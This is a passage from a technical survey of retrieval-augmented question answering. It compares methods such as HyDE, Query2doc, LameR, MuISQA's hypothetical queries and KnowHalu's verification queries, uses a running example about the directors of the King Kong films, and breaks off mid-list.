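PruneRAG accepts an answer only if its confidence, calculated from the probabilities of its tokens, is at least 0.95. Otherwise it splits the question further or, if it can't, searches for the main names in the question. For example, an answer with token probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.80 has a confidence of 0.92, so PruneRAG rejects it.

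With two 8-billion-parameter models, PruneRAG's F1 on three multi-step test sets averaged 5.45 points higher than that of the best competing method, and it ran 4.9 times as fast as other systems that search repeatedly. The confidence threshold accounts for a small part of this improvement. Removing it lowered the Qwen3 version's share of exactly correct answers by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points. When Jiao and colleagues also stopped the system from accepting any answer before the end, the loss on HotpotQA was 18.8 points. Much of PruneRAG's success therefore seems to come from stopping once it has an answer. A threshold also cannot catch mistakes that the model is confident about. For example, a model may be almost certain that Peter Jackson directed *King Kong* when the user means the 1933 film.

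Another defense is to search widely before following any one path. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PAR2-RAG*, argue that IRCoT and similar methods commit to a path too early, when they have little evidence. Their system first runs several searches on different aspects of the question and pools the results. It then works step by step, and after each step a language model decides whether the evidence is sufficient or another search is needed. For the King Kong question without a year, the first stage would have a good chance of finding the directors of all three films before the system pursued any one of them.

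With GPT-4.1, PAR2-RAG answered 61.5% of MuSiQue questions correctly, against 49.8% for IRCoT. Across four test sets, it retrieved all the needed documents for 69.3% of questions, against 59.5%. This is better evidence than MRR@10 that such methods also find the later passages. But combining the two stages helps less with stronger models. With GPT-5.2 set to reason at medium length, average accuracy was 82.3% for the full system, 80.3% for the wide search alone, 80.6% for the step-by-step stage alone and 67.5% for IRCoT. On some test sets, accuracy fell when the number of steps increased from seven to ten.

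A system can also recover from a missing answer by asking a broader question. Shi and colleagues describe a question that depends on the continent where the boxer Ulises Solís was born. Their system first searched for his birthplace and found nothing. It then dropped that sub-question, searched for the continent directly and found North America, which led to the right answer. A system that had to answer every sub-question might have guessed a city.

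All these defenses depend on reliably judging whether the evidence supports an answer. Kim and colleagues tested Hi-Q's judgment on MuSiQue. It declined to answer 49 of 50 questions they had made unanswerable, and wrongly declined 11 of 100 normal ones. These errors mostly lead to an unnecessary split, which is less harmful than building on a false answer. In FAIR-RAG, though, the evidence check was a frequent source of errors.

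A false step can also pass the check. One question in the D2F-ReAG study was which of two films had the director who died later. LogicRAG, an earlier system, retrieved a passage that dated one director's death to 1952, found no date for the other, and still gave an answer, which was wrong. D2F-ReAG split the question and answered correctly, but it dated the same director's death to 1988, contradicting that passage. The check still gave the comparison of the two dates its highest score. The answer was right only because the mistake did not change which director had died later.

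## Searching with a guessed answer

A system that splits the King Kong question has to find the title *Bad Taste* before it can search for the reviews. But the language model may have learned the title in training. If so, it can write a guessed answer to search with, such as "Peter Jackson's first feature, *Bad Taste*, received mixed reviews but later gained a cult following." One search with this text could find the reviews that a chain of sub-questions reaches only in its third round.

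Searching with a guessed answer is a form of query expansion, which means adding text to a query before the search. In the basic version, only the retriever receives the guess, and a guess that contains a mistake can still lead to the right passage.

### Why a guess can work better than the question

A question and the passage that answers it usually differ in wording. An embedding model normally needs training on many questions labeled with the right passage before it can place the two close together. Comparing one passage with another is easier, and a model can learn to do it from unlabeled text. A guessed answer reads like a passage, so searching with one turns the search into this easier comparison.

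A guess can also supply a missing name. The guess above contains the title *Bad Taste*, which appears in the reviews but not in the King Kong question.

The model can imitate the wording of a film review without having learned anything about the film, but it can supply the title only if it has learned, or happens to guess, who directed *King Kong* and which film he made first.

### Averaging several guesses

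Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, introduced HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings), which works as follows:

1. A language model receives the question and an instruction to write a passage that answers it.
2. The model writes N passages, which differ because it picks its words partly at random.
3. The embedding model turns each passage, and the question itself, into a vector.
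4. The system averages these vectors and retrieves the real passages closest to the average.

With f for the embedding model, d₁ to d_N for the guessed passages and q for the question, the averaged vector is

v = [f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1)

Averaging the guesses' vectors preserves what they have in common and weakens details that appear in only one. Suppose two guesses both mention *Bad Taste* but each adds a different invented detail, and their vectors are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). The first number represents the film and the other two represent the invented details. Without the question's vector, the average is (0.8, 0.3, 0.3), so the film's value stays the same and the value for each invented detail is halved. Gao and colleagues also expected the embedding model to filter out false details, because a vector cannot hold everything in a text. Averaging does not remove a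 mistake that all the guesses share, such as the wrong film.

They tested HyDE with Contriever, a dense retriever trained on unlabeled text. The table shows NDCG@10 scores, out of 100, on TREC DL19, a set of 43 web search queries, using guesses written by models of different sizes. The last column uses a version of Contriever trained further on labeled questions.

| Guesses written by | Contriever | Contriever with labeled training |
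|---|---|---|
| No guess | 44.5 | 62.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 48.9 | 60.2 |
| Cohere model, 52 billion | 53.8 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 model, 175 billion | 61.3 | 67.4 |

The largest model's guesses improved ordinary Contriever almost as much as training on labeled data did. Once the retriever had that training, only the largest model's guesses improved it further, and they added just 0.3 points on a similar test set from 2020. Gao and colleagues therefore recommended HyDE mainly for new search systems, which have no record of past searches to train on.

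### Keeping the question in the query

HyDE averages the question's vector with those of N guesses, so with eight guesses the question has a ninth of the weight. *Query2doc* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023) gives the question more weight. Its method writes a single guess and appends it to the question. For keyword search, it also repeats the question five times so that a long guess doesn't outweigh a short question. The 12-word King Kong question would make up 13% of a query with an 80-word guess, and repeating it five times raises its share to 43%.

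On DL19, BM25 scored 51.2 with the question, 48.7 with the guess alone and 66.2 with both. So the guess was a slightly worse query than the question, but it added useful words that the question lacked. Dense retrievers gained less, with a basic one improving by 4.0 points and the strongest by only 0.6.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model was asked who sings the theme song of the television series *Monk*. Its guess correctly named Randy Newman and "It's a Jungle Out There", but said the series had used the song since its premiere in 2002. The song actually became the theme a year later. This mistake probably does little harm to the search, because the singer and the title are much more distinctive than the date.

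Later studies also favor keeping the question prominent. Zhang (2026), in *Query Expansion Should Be Coordinated*, compared methods on seven collections with hybrid retrieval, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write the guesses. The question alone gave an average NDCG@10 of 0.457. Query2doc raised this to 0.473, but HyDE lowered it to 0.411, even though only the dense half of the search used HyDE's guesses and the keyword half used the original question. HyDE is still used, with the same split between dense and keyword search, in a biomedical search system that *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes.

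Barron, Trotter and colleagues (2026), in *Generated Query Expansion Still Helps Strong Sparse Retrieval*, varied the weight of the question relative to the added text. They used SPLADE-v3, a strong retriever that matches words and has learned to add related ones, and had the language model gpt-oss-120b write the added text. Four kinds of text, from lists of search terms to whole passages, all improved the average results on three scientific collections. The improvement held in all 90 settings that gave the question at least 30% of the weight, but disappeared in 11 of the 24 settings that gave it less. Shuffling the words of the added text made almost no difference, so with this retriever the benefit came from the vocabulary rather than from passage-like sentences.

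Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026), in *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, got the opposite result with a SPLADE retriever on one of the same collections, a set of articles about COVID-19. Query2doc lowered NDCG@10 from 0.727 to 0.639 in their test but raised it from 0.728 to 0.792 in Barron and colleagues' test. Jaiswal and colleagues used a much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, to write the guesses. The weighting may also have differed, since Barron and colleagues gave the question half of the weight. Neither study separates these two explanations.

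Zhang's own method restricts the guesses further. The prompt tells the model not to invent a specific answer, and the keyword search multiplies each passage's score for the question by its score for the question plus the guesses. A passage that shares no words with the question therefore scores zero, even if it matches the guesses. This method had the highest average of the guess-based methods Zhang reproduced (0.475), but it would work badly for the King Kong question. The guesses could not mention *Bad Taste*, and the keyword search would exclude the film's reviews. Under such restrictions, guesses can still improve the wording of a search, but they can't supply a missing name.

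### Guessing after a first search

HyDE and Query2doc write their guesses without any information about the collection. Shen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Strong Zero-Shot Retriever*, addressed this with LameR, which searches twice:

1. BM25 searches with the question and returns ten passages.
2. The language model receives the question and these passages, with a warning that most of them are wrong, and writes five possible answers.
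3. BM25 searches again with a query that combines the five answers with copies of the question.

On DL19, LameR scored 69.1, against 61.3 for HyDE. LameR used a newer model, GPT-3.5, but Shen and colleagues report that HyDE performed about the same with GPT-3.5 as with its older model.

The passages help partly by showing the model what texts in the collection look like. Even ten passages picked at random worked surprisingly well. Shen and colleagues say this is because these passages show the model the subject and format without offering plausible wrong answers. Passages already marked as relevant helped far more, raising the score to 84.0, though the model could then copy their wording into the query.

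The first results can also mislead the model. Showing it only the top passage worked worse than showing it none, and running LameR a second time on its own results lowered the score to 68.1. Shen and colleagues suspect that a wrong guess retrieves passages that resemble the right ones closely enough to mislead the model again.

For the King Kong question, most of the first results would be about the giant ape. They might name the directors, which would help the model guess their first films. But they might also lead it to guess about the reviews of *King Kong*, and the second search would then return more results about the ape.

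### When the model does not know the answer

In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) tested how much these methods depend on the model's knowledge. They first asked the model each question without retrieval and split the questions by whether it answered correctly. For two test sets with short answers, the model's answer had to match the reference exactly. For MS MARCO (web searches) and BioASQ (biomedical questions), GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, and partly correct ones counted as correct.

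They then compared searches with and without a Query2doc guess. The table shows how much a guess written by Llama 3 8B changed NDCG@10, in points out of 100.

| Test set | BM25, answer unknown | BM25, answer known | Contriever, answer unknown | Contriever, answer known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | −1.13 | +4.00 | −14.10 | −8.24 |
| Natural Questions | +7.42 | +9.44 | −2.34 | +2.52 |
| TriviaQA | +3.18 | +3.93 | −1.92 | +0.34 |
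| BioASQ | +1.55 | +1.09 | −10.02 | −1.89 |

The change was more favorable for known questions in seven of the eight comparisons. This may be partly because the known questions sometimes started lower and had more room to improve. On MS MARCO, BM25 without a guess scored 20.05 on the known questions and 27.24 on the unknown ones. But this can't explain the TriviaQA result for Contriever, where the known questions started higher and still did better.

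The guesses often made Contriever's results worse even when the model knew the answer, although Gao and colleagues had found large gains with a retriever of that name. Abe and colleagues probably used a different version, trained with labels, which has less to gain from guesses. Without guesses, their Contriever scored far above BM25 on MS MARCO, while Gao and colleagues' version, trained without labels, scored below BM25 on DL19, whose queries come from the same source. Jaiswal and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of many retrievers, which also found that guesses helped stronger retrievers less and often made the strongest ones worse.

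Abe and colleagues attribute much of the harm to wrong names. On MS MARCO with BM25, guessed answers improved the search for unknown "how" questions but not for unknown "what" and "who" questions, probably because answers to "how" questions contain fewer names. For example, if the model wrongly guesses that Jackson's first film was *Braindead*, which he made five years after *Bad Taste*, BM25 gives the rare word "Braindead" a lot of weight and returns reviews of the wrong film. Rephrasing the question without guessing an answer never made the results worse in this comparison.

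Most other unsupported words seem to matter less. Jaiswal and colleagues call an added term hallucinated if it appears in no document marked as relevant, even if it is accurate. About two-thirds of the terms added by HyDE and Query2doc were hallucinated in this sense. Their filter cut the number of these terms per query from 28 with Query2doc and 57 with HyDE to about four. Yet the average NDCG@10 on four of their collections changed little, from 0.411 with Query2doc and 0.399 with HyDE to 0.403 with the filter.

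Abe and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which date from early 2024. Current models know more, so fewer questions about public information would fall into the unknown group. But a guess about a company's private files is still likely to contain wrong names.

### When the guess already contains the evidence

If a guess works best when the model knows the answer, good results on a test set may partly reflect what the model has memorized. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) examined this "knowledge leakage" on three fact-checking datasets in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*. GPT-4o-mini compared each sentence of a guess with the evidence that people had marked for the claim. A guess counted as matched if the evidence implied at least one of its sentences, excluding those that merely repeated the claim.

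Across seven language models, 28% to 84% of the guesses were matched, depending on the model, method and test set. The table shows recall at 5, in percent, on FEVER (claims from Wikipedia) and SciFact (scientific claims), using guesses written by GPT-4o-mini.

| Test set and method | No guess, all claims | Guess, all claims | Guess matched | Guess not matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, Query2doc | 31.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
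| FEVER, HyDE | 26.8 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 23.4 |
| SciFact, Query2doc | 51.2 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 45.9 |
| SciFact, HyDE | 55.1 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 50.8 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the methods helped consistently only when the guess already contained some of the evidence. The table does not quite establish this, because its scores for searching without a guess cover all claims. Claims that the model knows little about may be obscure and hard to search for by any method. To show that guesses containing none of the evidence do harm, one would have to run the plain search on the same claims that produced those guesses.

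Abe and colleagues compared each group's score with a guess to its score without one. With BM25, guesses improved the search on three of the four test sets even when the model could not answer the question. A guess can therefore help without containing the right answer, perhaps because it adds related vocabulary. It may also contain part of the evidence, since a model can know facts about a subject and still get the final answer wrong.

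Even so, leakage makes it harder to interpret results on public test sets. Most of these sets draw on encyclopedias, web pages and scientific articles that models have probably seen in training. A method that raises recall by ten points on Wikipedia may raise it much less on internal company reports or articles published after the model was trained. Someone who asks about *Bad Taste* still benefits, because the film is well documented and they don't care how the system found the reviews. But a model that can already write the answer needs retrieval mainly to check it and provide sources.

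### When the answer needs several papers

A specialized collection is a harder test than web search. In *AstroGenesis*, Sahakyan, Khachatryan and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant for the study of blazars, galaxies with a jet of matter pointing toward Earth. It searches about 21,000 papers, first collecting a large pool of candidates and then ranking them. To test HyDE, the researchers changed only the query.

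They used 209 questions that each required one particular paper and 154 for which several papers could be relevant, 6.1 on average.

| | Question only | HyDE |
|---|---|---|
| One paper needed: recall in the candidate pool | 0.961 | 0.941 |
| One paper needed: recall at 10 | 0.803 | 0.744 |
| Several papers needed: recall in the candidate pool | 0.920 | 0.943 |
| Several papers needed: recall at 10 | 0.497 | 0.487 |

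When the answer needed several papers, HyDE brought more of them into the pool (a statistically significant gain) but not into the top ten. When the answer needed one paper, HyDE did not help at either stage and significantly worsened the ranking.

Sahakyan and colleagues suggest that the guesses were too general. HyDE generated text resembling a paper's abstract, while the system searched excerpts from the body, which describe particular observations and methods. A broad guess may match more of the relevant papers but dilute the precise terms that identify a single one.

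The pool figures for the second set of questions are probably too high. Two language models decided which papers were relevant, mostly from papers that some version of the system had already retrieved, so relevant papers that every version missed were rarely counted. This affects the comparison between HyDE and the plain question less, because both were scored against the same list.

The working system does not use HyDE, but Sahakyan and colleagues plan to try using it to collect candidates, while still ranking them against the original question. This should work well for questions full of specific scientific terms. It would work less well for the King Kong question, because ranking against the original question would probably place the reviews of *Bad Taste* too low.

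### When the question has several readings

Gao and colleagues state that HyDE assumes an unambiguous question and leave ambiguous ones to future work. Yet *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes HyDE as a way to improve recall for underspecified queries. A guess can help when a question is merely short or vaguely worded, but the averaged vector causes problems when the question has several distinct readings.

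Suppose the reviews of Jackson's first film have the vector (1, 0, 0), those of Cooper and Schoedsack's (0, 1, 0), and those of Guillermin's (0, 0, 1). If six of eight guesses are about Jackson and two are about Cooper and Schoedsack, their average, again leaving out the question, is (0.75, 0.25, 0). The three sets of reviews score 0.75, 0.25 and 0 by dot product with this average. Passages on the plot or cast of *Bad Taste* could easily score more than 0.25 and push the reviews of *Grass* out of the results.

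An even mix of guesses doesn't solve the problem. Their average lies midway between the three sets of reviews, so a general article about film directors can outrank all of the reviews, as in the example of the moons of Mars and Venus.

One of the test sets Abe and colleagues used consists of web searches with several subtopics, and they counted a search as highly ambiguous if it had four or more. With BM25, adding a Query2doc guess lowered recall at 100 by 13.90 points for these searches and by 5.37 points for the less ambiguous ones. However, NDCG@10 for the highly ambiguous searches rose by 13.58 points. The guess therefore improved the top ten results but pushed relevant pages out of the top 100, as we would expect if it favored some subtopics over others.

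The effect depends on the kind of ambiguity. On AmbigQA, searching with guessed answers using BM25 raised recall at 100 by 13.14 points for ambiguous questions and 16.64 for clear ones. Most of the ambiguity in that set concerns events, dates or properties, rather than which person or thing the question means. Abe and colleagues suggest that this makes the passages for different readings similar, so a guess about one reading can also find passages for another.

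They also tested whether guesses favor well-known readings, using Wikipedia questions about names with at least four meanings and ranking those meanings by page views. Guesses generally helped, or at least did no harm, when the relevant passages concerned the most popular meanings, but the benefit faded for rarer ones. Greater knowledge may not remove this bias, because under the standard prompt the model still writes only one passage to answer the question. Even a model with information about all three *King Kong* films may write about the most famous director every time.

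If that director is Peter Jackson, the guess is very useful to someone who means the 2005 film, because it supplies both bridge entities, Jackson and *Bad Taste*, and makes the reviews easy to find. For someone who means the 1933 film, it makes the search worse, because the added words match passages about Jackson instead of those about *Grass*. Someone who means the 1976 film has the same problem finding passages about *High Jinks in Society* and *Torment*. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026), a paper on medical questions, points out that HyDE, Query2doc and similar methods have no way to counteract a plausible but wrong interpretation.

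Guessing an answer for each director would cover all three readings of the question, but only if the system searches with each guess separately instead of averaging the guesses' embeddings into one vector.

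## Combining sub-questions with candidate answers

A sub-question asks for one fact but often lacks the name needed to search for it. A guessed answer contains names, but it mixes several facts and often covers only one reading of the question. Some systems therefore guess an answer first and then split it into many short queries, each of which can contain a name.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering*, measured how much a missing name hurts retrieval. They split 300 questions from each of MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA into sub-questions and compared the searches for the first two. Recall at 2 was on average 18.29% lower for the second sub-question, which often had only a phrase like "this author" in place of the name. Their system, ChainRAG, fills in the name after answering the first sub-question.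 A correct guess at that answer supplies the name before the first sub-question is answered.

### From one question to many guessed facts

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MuISQA*, developed such a method for questions that ask for several facts about several things. They call it hypothetical query generation:

1. A language model writes several plausible answers to the question.
2. It splits each answer into short factual statements, one for each thing the question asks about.
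3. The retriever searches with every statement separately.
4. Software merges the ranked lists by reciprocal rank fusion, and the best ten passages go to the generator.

With M candidate answers and L facts in each, the system runs M × L searches. One of Li and colleagues' questions is which drugs can treat Alzheimer's disease, and what each drug's active molecule and side effects are. Suppose the model proposes aducanumab and gantenerumab. The statements for aducanumab might be "Aducanumab treats Alzheimer's disease", "Aducanumab is an antibody against amyloid" and "Aducanumab can cause headaches". Three corresponding statements about gantenerumab bring the total to six searches. An article that reports headaches among patients on aducanumab is now close to one of the queries, even if it doesn't explain how the drug works.

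For the King Kong question without a year, three candidate answers would give nine statements:

| Reading | Director | First film | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Cooper and Schoedsack directed the 1933 *King Kong* | Cooper and Schoedsack's first film was *Grass* | Critics praised *Grass* |
| 1976 | John Guillermin directed the 1976 *King Kong* | Guillermin's first feature was *High Jinks in Society* | The trade press liked *High Jinks in Society* |
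| 2005 | Peter Jackson directed the 2005 *King Kong* | Jackson's first feature was *Bad Taste* | Critics gave *Bad Taste* mixed reviews |

All nine searches can run at once, while a chain of sub-questions needs three rounds.

The merged list is a weak point because the answer needs nine passages and the generator receives only ten, so two unneeded passages are enough to push out a needed one. Rank fusion makes this likely because it can again place a biography of Jackson above the reviews.

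The method also depends on the model proposing all three directors. If every candidate answer is about Jackson, the three searches all cover the same reading of the question. Some models also return no guess. Ran, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge*, reworded their prompt to ask for an answer that "could be true" because the first version produced no guess for some questions.

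### Why several short guesses cover more than one long one

Li and colleagues argue that one topic usually dominates a long guessed passage. A paragraph on an Alzheimer's drug may spend five sentences on side effects and one on the active molecule. Passages on side effects can then crowd out those on the molecule, as with the question about the moons of Mars and Venus. Two separate statements, one on each topic, would each be close to the passage on that topic.

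In *MMLF*, Kuo, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model write three guessed passages per question, then compared two ways of using them to search five collections. Joining the question and the three passages into one query gave an average recall at 1,000 of 69.8%. Searching with the question and each passage separately, then fusing the result lists, gave 73.5%. Their embedding model cuts off long inputs, which may explain some of the difference.

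Separate searches also limit the effect of a mistake. In one long query, a false name shifts the whole vector, but among nine separate statements it affects only those that contain it. A wrong bridge entity still affects more than one statement. If the model wrongly gives *Braindead* as Jackson's first film, both the second and the third statement about him are wrong.

But short statements can leave out information the search needs. For a question about who owned the Colts football team when it left Baltimore, Li and colleagues' system searched with "They left Baltimore in 1984", which omits the team's name, the kind of omission that Zhu and colleagues found so harmful. Splitting a query with many conditions before the first search causes a similar loss. Yin and colleagues traced the resulting lower scores mainly to correct documents that the search missed entirely.

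Li and colleagues' method, as they describe it, also leaves the original question out of the search. Including it requires one more query. In Kuo and colleagues' test, including the original question raised recall at 1,000 from 71.5% to 73.5%.

### A test on 500 science questions

To test their method, Li and colleagues built a dataset, also called MuISQA, with 100 questions in each of five subjects: biology, chemistry, geography, medicine and physics. They collected 20 research articles per question by keyword search, without removing irrelevant ones. DeepSeek-V3, one of the four models they later tested, drafted the reference answers from the articles, and five people checked and corrected them.

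At least some reference answers are poor. In one published example, the question is about the catalysts of the Betti reaction, an organic reaction, but the reference answer lists Factor XIIa, a blood-clotting enzyme. Errors like this probably affect all the methods, but they make small differences between them harder to trust.

The table gives the results with Qwen2.5-72B. "Facts retrieved" is the share of reference facts that the retrieved passages contain. Accuracy is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and coverage is the share of reference answers that the system gives.

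| Searched with | Facts retrieved | Answer accuracy | Answer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 61.2% | 56.7% | 46.6% |
| A reworded question | 63.1% | 54.8% | 47.2% |
| Sub-questions | 62.9% | 54.8% | 45.6% |
| One guess (HyDE) | 63.5% | 56.5% | 46.7% |
| Several guesses, split into statements | 67.5% | 57.8% | 49.1% |

Sub-questions alone added 1.7 points to the facts retrieved and a guess alone added 2.3, while the combined method added 6.3. The combined gain was larger than the sum of the other two with all four models, which could mean that splitting and guessing strengthen each other.

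The comparison can't establish this, because the methods differ in more than splitting and guessing. The sub-question method divides a question into core, background and follow-up parts, while the combined method divides its guesses differently. HyDE searches with a single vector, while the combined method runs many searches and merges the results. More searches might help even without guesses. Li and colleagues did not run a clean test, which would turn splitting and guessing on and off separately while keeping the number of searches and the merging the same.

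Kuo and colleagues' results come closer to such a test. These are averages over their five collections, out of 100:

| Searched with | Recall at 1,000 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 66.4 | 33.8 |
| The question and three rewordings | 68.9 | 35.9 |
| The question joined to one guess | 70.8 | 42.2 |
| The question and a guess for each rewording | 73.5 | 44.2 |

Rewordings alone raised recall by 2.5 points, a guess alone by 4.5, and the two together by 7.1, close to the sum of 7.0. The gains in NDCG@10 also added up almost exactly, so the two techniques seem to have helped independently on these collections.

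But Kuo and colleagues' rewordings are different versions of the whole question, not the steps of a chain. On HotpotQA, which they tested separately, rewordings alone barely changed NDCG@10 (64.8, against 65.0 for the original question), a guessed answer without rewordings raised it to 70.8, and the combination raised it to 73.2. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, so the techniques may reinforce each other on multi-step questions, though one test set is limited evidence.

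The answers in Li and colleagues' test improved less than the search did. Averaged over the four models, the combined method retrieved 5 points more of the reference facts than plain search, but accuracy rose by only about 2.5 points and coverage by about 3. The models probably already knew some of the newly retrieved facts, and they must have overlooked others. The gain in accuracy ranged from 0.4 points with Qwen3-235B to 5.5 with DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 had the smallest gain in retrieval. Even with the combined method, the answers covered only about half of the reference answers.

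### The MuSiQue comparison

Li and colleagues also tested their method on standard multi-step questions. They report that on MuSiQue it answered 44.0% of questions exactly right and had a recall at 10 of 89.8%. ChainRAG, the best earlier system in their comparison, scored 39.0% and 74.8%, and plain retrieval scored 8.2% and 47.0%.

The systems in this comparison did not all use the same generator. The scores for ChainRAG and one other system are identical to those that Zhu and colleagues published for Qwen2.5-72B. But Zhu and colleagues' plain retrieval with that model answered 16.5% of the questions exactly right, twice the figure in Li and colleagues' table, which must therefore come from a different setup. Later tests by *GRASP* (2026) and *SEARCH-R* (2026) also gave very different scores for two of the competing systems:

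| System | Exactly right on MuSiQue, in Li and colleagues' table | In other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 8.2% | 16.5% to 28.0%, depending on the generator (Zhu and colleagues) |
| GeAR, a graph-based system | 19.0% | 30.8% with Qwen3-32B, 41.4% with Gemini 3 Flash (*GRASP*) |
| ChainRAG | 39.0% | 30.0% (*SEARCH-R*) |

A change of generator or setup can thus move a score by more than 20 points, far more than the 5 points between Li and colleagues' method and ChainRAG. Li and colleagues don't state which generator they used for their MuSiQue score. The two systems probably didn't answer the same questions either. Zhu and colleagues' scores for exact answers are all multiples of half a point, as expected with 200 questions, but Li and colleagues' 44.03% is not a possible score on 200 questions.

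The high recall at 10 is consistent with guessed statements supplying missing names, but recall also depends on how many passages the system searched, which Li and colleagues don't report. Their result on MuSiQue is therefore promising but weak evidence that the method is better than its competitors.

### Larger models guess better

Li and colleagues varied the size of the model that writes the guesses. That model also wrote the final answers, so only the share of facts retrieved isolates the quality of the guesses.

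| Model | Facts retrieved |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 67.5% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 66.4% |

Plain search retrieved about 61.3%, so the two small models' guesses were hardly worth the extra searches. The benefit appeared only once the model reached 72 billion parameters, and it was no greater with the largest model. We would expect this if the guesses help by supplying facts that small models haven't learned.

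Kuo and colleagues found a much smaller difference. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the guesses instead of the 70-billion-parameter one, average recall at 1,000 fell only from 73.5% to 72.4%, and NDCG@10 hardly changed. Their system keeps the original question as a separate query, which limits the harm from a bad guess. Its guesses are also whole passages, which can add useful vocabulary even when their facts are wrong, whereas a short statement adds little beyond its names and one fact.

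### When a false statement finds the right passage

Li and colleagues conclude that hallucinated (false) guesses can sometimes help. In one of their examples, the model made an incorrect statement about Francis Bacon's father in response to a MuSiQue question, but the similarity between the query and the needed passage rose from 0.382 to 0.645, and the search found the passage.

In experiments by Abe and colleagues, by contrast, guesses generally helped less when the model didn't know the answer. Their averages over whole test sets are stronger evidence than a single case chosen as an illustration. A higher similarity score also doesn't guarantee better retrieval, because a guess can raise the scores of irrelevant passages even more.

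The two findings are compatible if the effect of a wrong guess depends on which part is wrong. An embedding model compares whole texts, so a statement about the right person and the right relationship can be close to the needed passage despite a false detail. A wrong name, which Abe and colleagues blamed for much of the harm, can lead the search to passages about the wrong subject. For a question about *Bad Taste*, the false statement "Critics hated *Bad Taste*" would probably still find the film's reviews, while the true statement "Critics liked *Braindead*" would find reviews of the wrong film.

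Testing this explanation properly would require sorting false guesses by whether the error is in a bridge entity or a detail, then comparing the needed passage's rank with and without the guess for the same questions, which none of these studies did.

Writing several candidate answers protects against a wrong name only if the answers differ. Jaiswal and colleagues draw on a theory that a model hallucinates when a strong false association outweighs the correct ones. If the model associates Jackson's early career mainly with *Braindead*, it may name that film in every candidate answer.

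### Rewriting the query from retrieved evidence

Yun and Kim (2026), in *Query, Decompose, Compress*, avoid generating new facts at all because guesses can be false. They argue that the text a language model adds to a multi-step query often contains irrelevant or noisy material. Their system, DeCoR, splits the question into explicit reasoning steps. It also condenses the evidence scattered across the documents found so far into a short summary, which becomes part of the final query.

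For the King Kong question, the first search might return a long production history that mentions Peter Jackson and his start with *Bad Taste*. The summary would keep those names and drop the rest, so the next search could find the reviews. Yun and Kim report that DeCoR, with a relatively small language model, retrieved better than strong competitors that used larger models. That makes sense, because summarizing a passage requires less knowledge than writing an answer from memory.

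Unlike DeCoR, which can add only names that the first search found, a guess can supply a name that no retrieved document contains. A system for private files should therefore give retrieved evidence priority over guesses. But for questions about well-known films, a guess may be the only quick way to get from *King Kong* to *Bad Taste*.

*Reason to Retrieve* (2025) describes another compromise, a system that splits a complex query and adds an explanation to each sub-question without trying to answer it. A small model trained on a larger model's output did this at least as well as the larger one, so the approach seems to depend less on stored knowledge.

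Rewriting a query can introduce errors even when it adds no facts. When asked about the funding of a startup called Ryse, Ran and colleagues' system often "corrected" the name to "rise". Searching with the original wording as well guards against this.

### Candidates as hypotheses to check

In all these methods, the guess only has to lead to the right passage. A system can also treat a candidate answer as a hypothesis and search for evidence that supports or contradicts it.

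*KnowHalu* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses both an open query, which leaves out the candidate answer ("Who composed the score for 'Star Wars'?"), and a candidate-specific query, which includes it ("Did Joy Williams compose the score for 'Star Wars'?"). The composer was John Williams, so the second query may return passages about Joy Williams instead.

They tested the queries on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, each with one correct and one false answer. A 7-billion-parameter model searched Wikipedia step by step and then judged each answer. These are the results when it worked from short text summaries of the passages:

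| Queries used | False answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate-specific only | 66.0% | 64.9% | 65.5% |
| Open only | 70.4% | 60.7% | 65.6% |
| Both | 68.2% | 69.9% | 69.1% |

The candidate-specific query works better for correct answers and worse for false ones because it includes the candidate's name, whether right or wrong. Using both queries raised the average by 3.5 points and roughly halved the share of false answers on which the model could not decide.

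Much of this gain may come from giving the model more text. Each query returned two passages, so the pair returned up to four. When Zhang and colleagues used both queries but kept only one passage from each, the average was 65.2%, no better than with either query alone. They did not test a single query with four passages, so it is unclear whether the second query adds anything besides more text.

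The checks are also slow. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, reran KnowHalu on questions that came with the relevant passages. Writing the queries took eight hours, and judging the answers took three more. A small classifier that compared each answer directly with the passages was equally accurate, at about 77%, and took ten minutes. Elaborate queries are therefore worth the extra time only if the system still has to find the evidence.

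For the King Kong question, a system might check the candidate *Braindead* by asking "Was *Braindead* Peter Jackson's first feature?" The search would return many articles about *Braindead*, but few would mention that it was not his first. Searching for "What was Peter Jackson's first feature?" is more likely to find *Bad Taste*, because the question doesn't steer the search toward either film.

### Testing each candidate against every requirement

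Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, combine candidates with sub-questions in a different order. Their system splits the question into requirements that a correct answer has to meet, and then checks complete answers against them:

1. The model lists the m requirements in the question.
2. A search agent looks for an answer and proposes a candidate.
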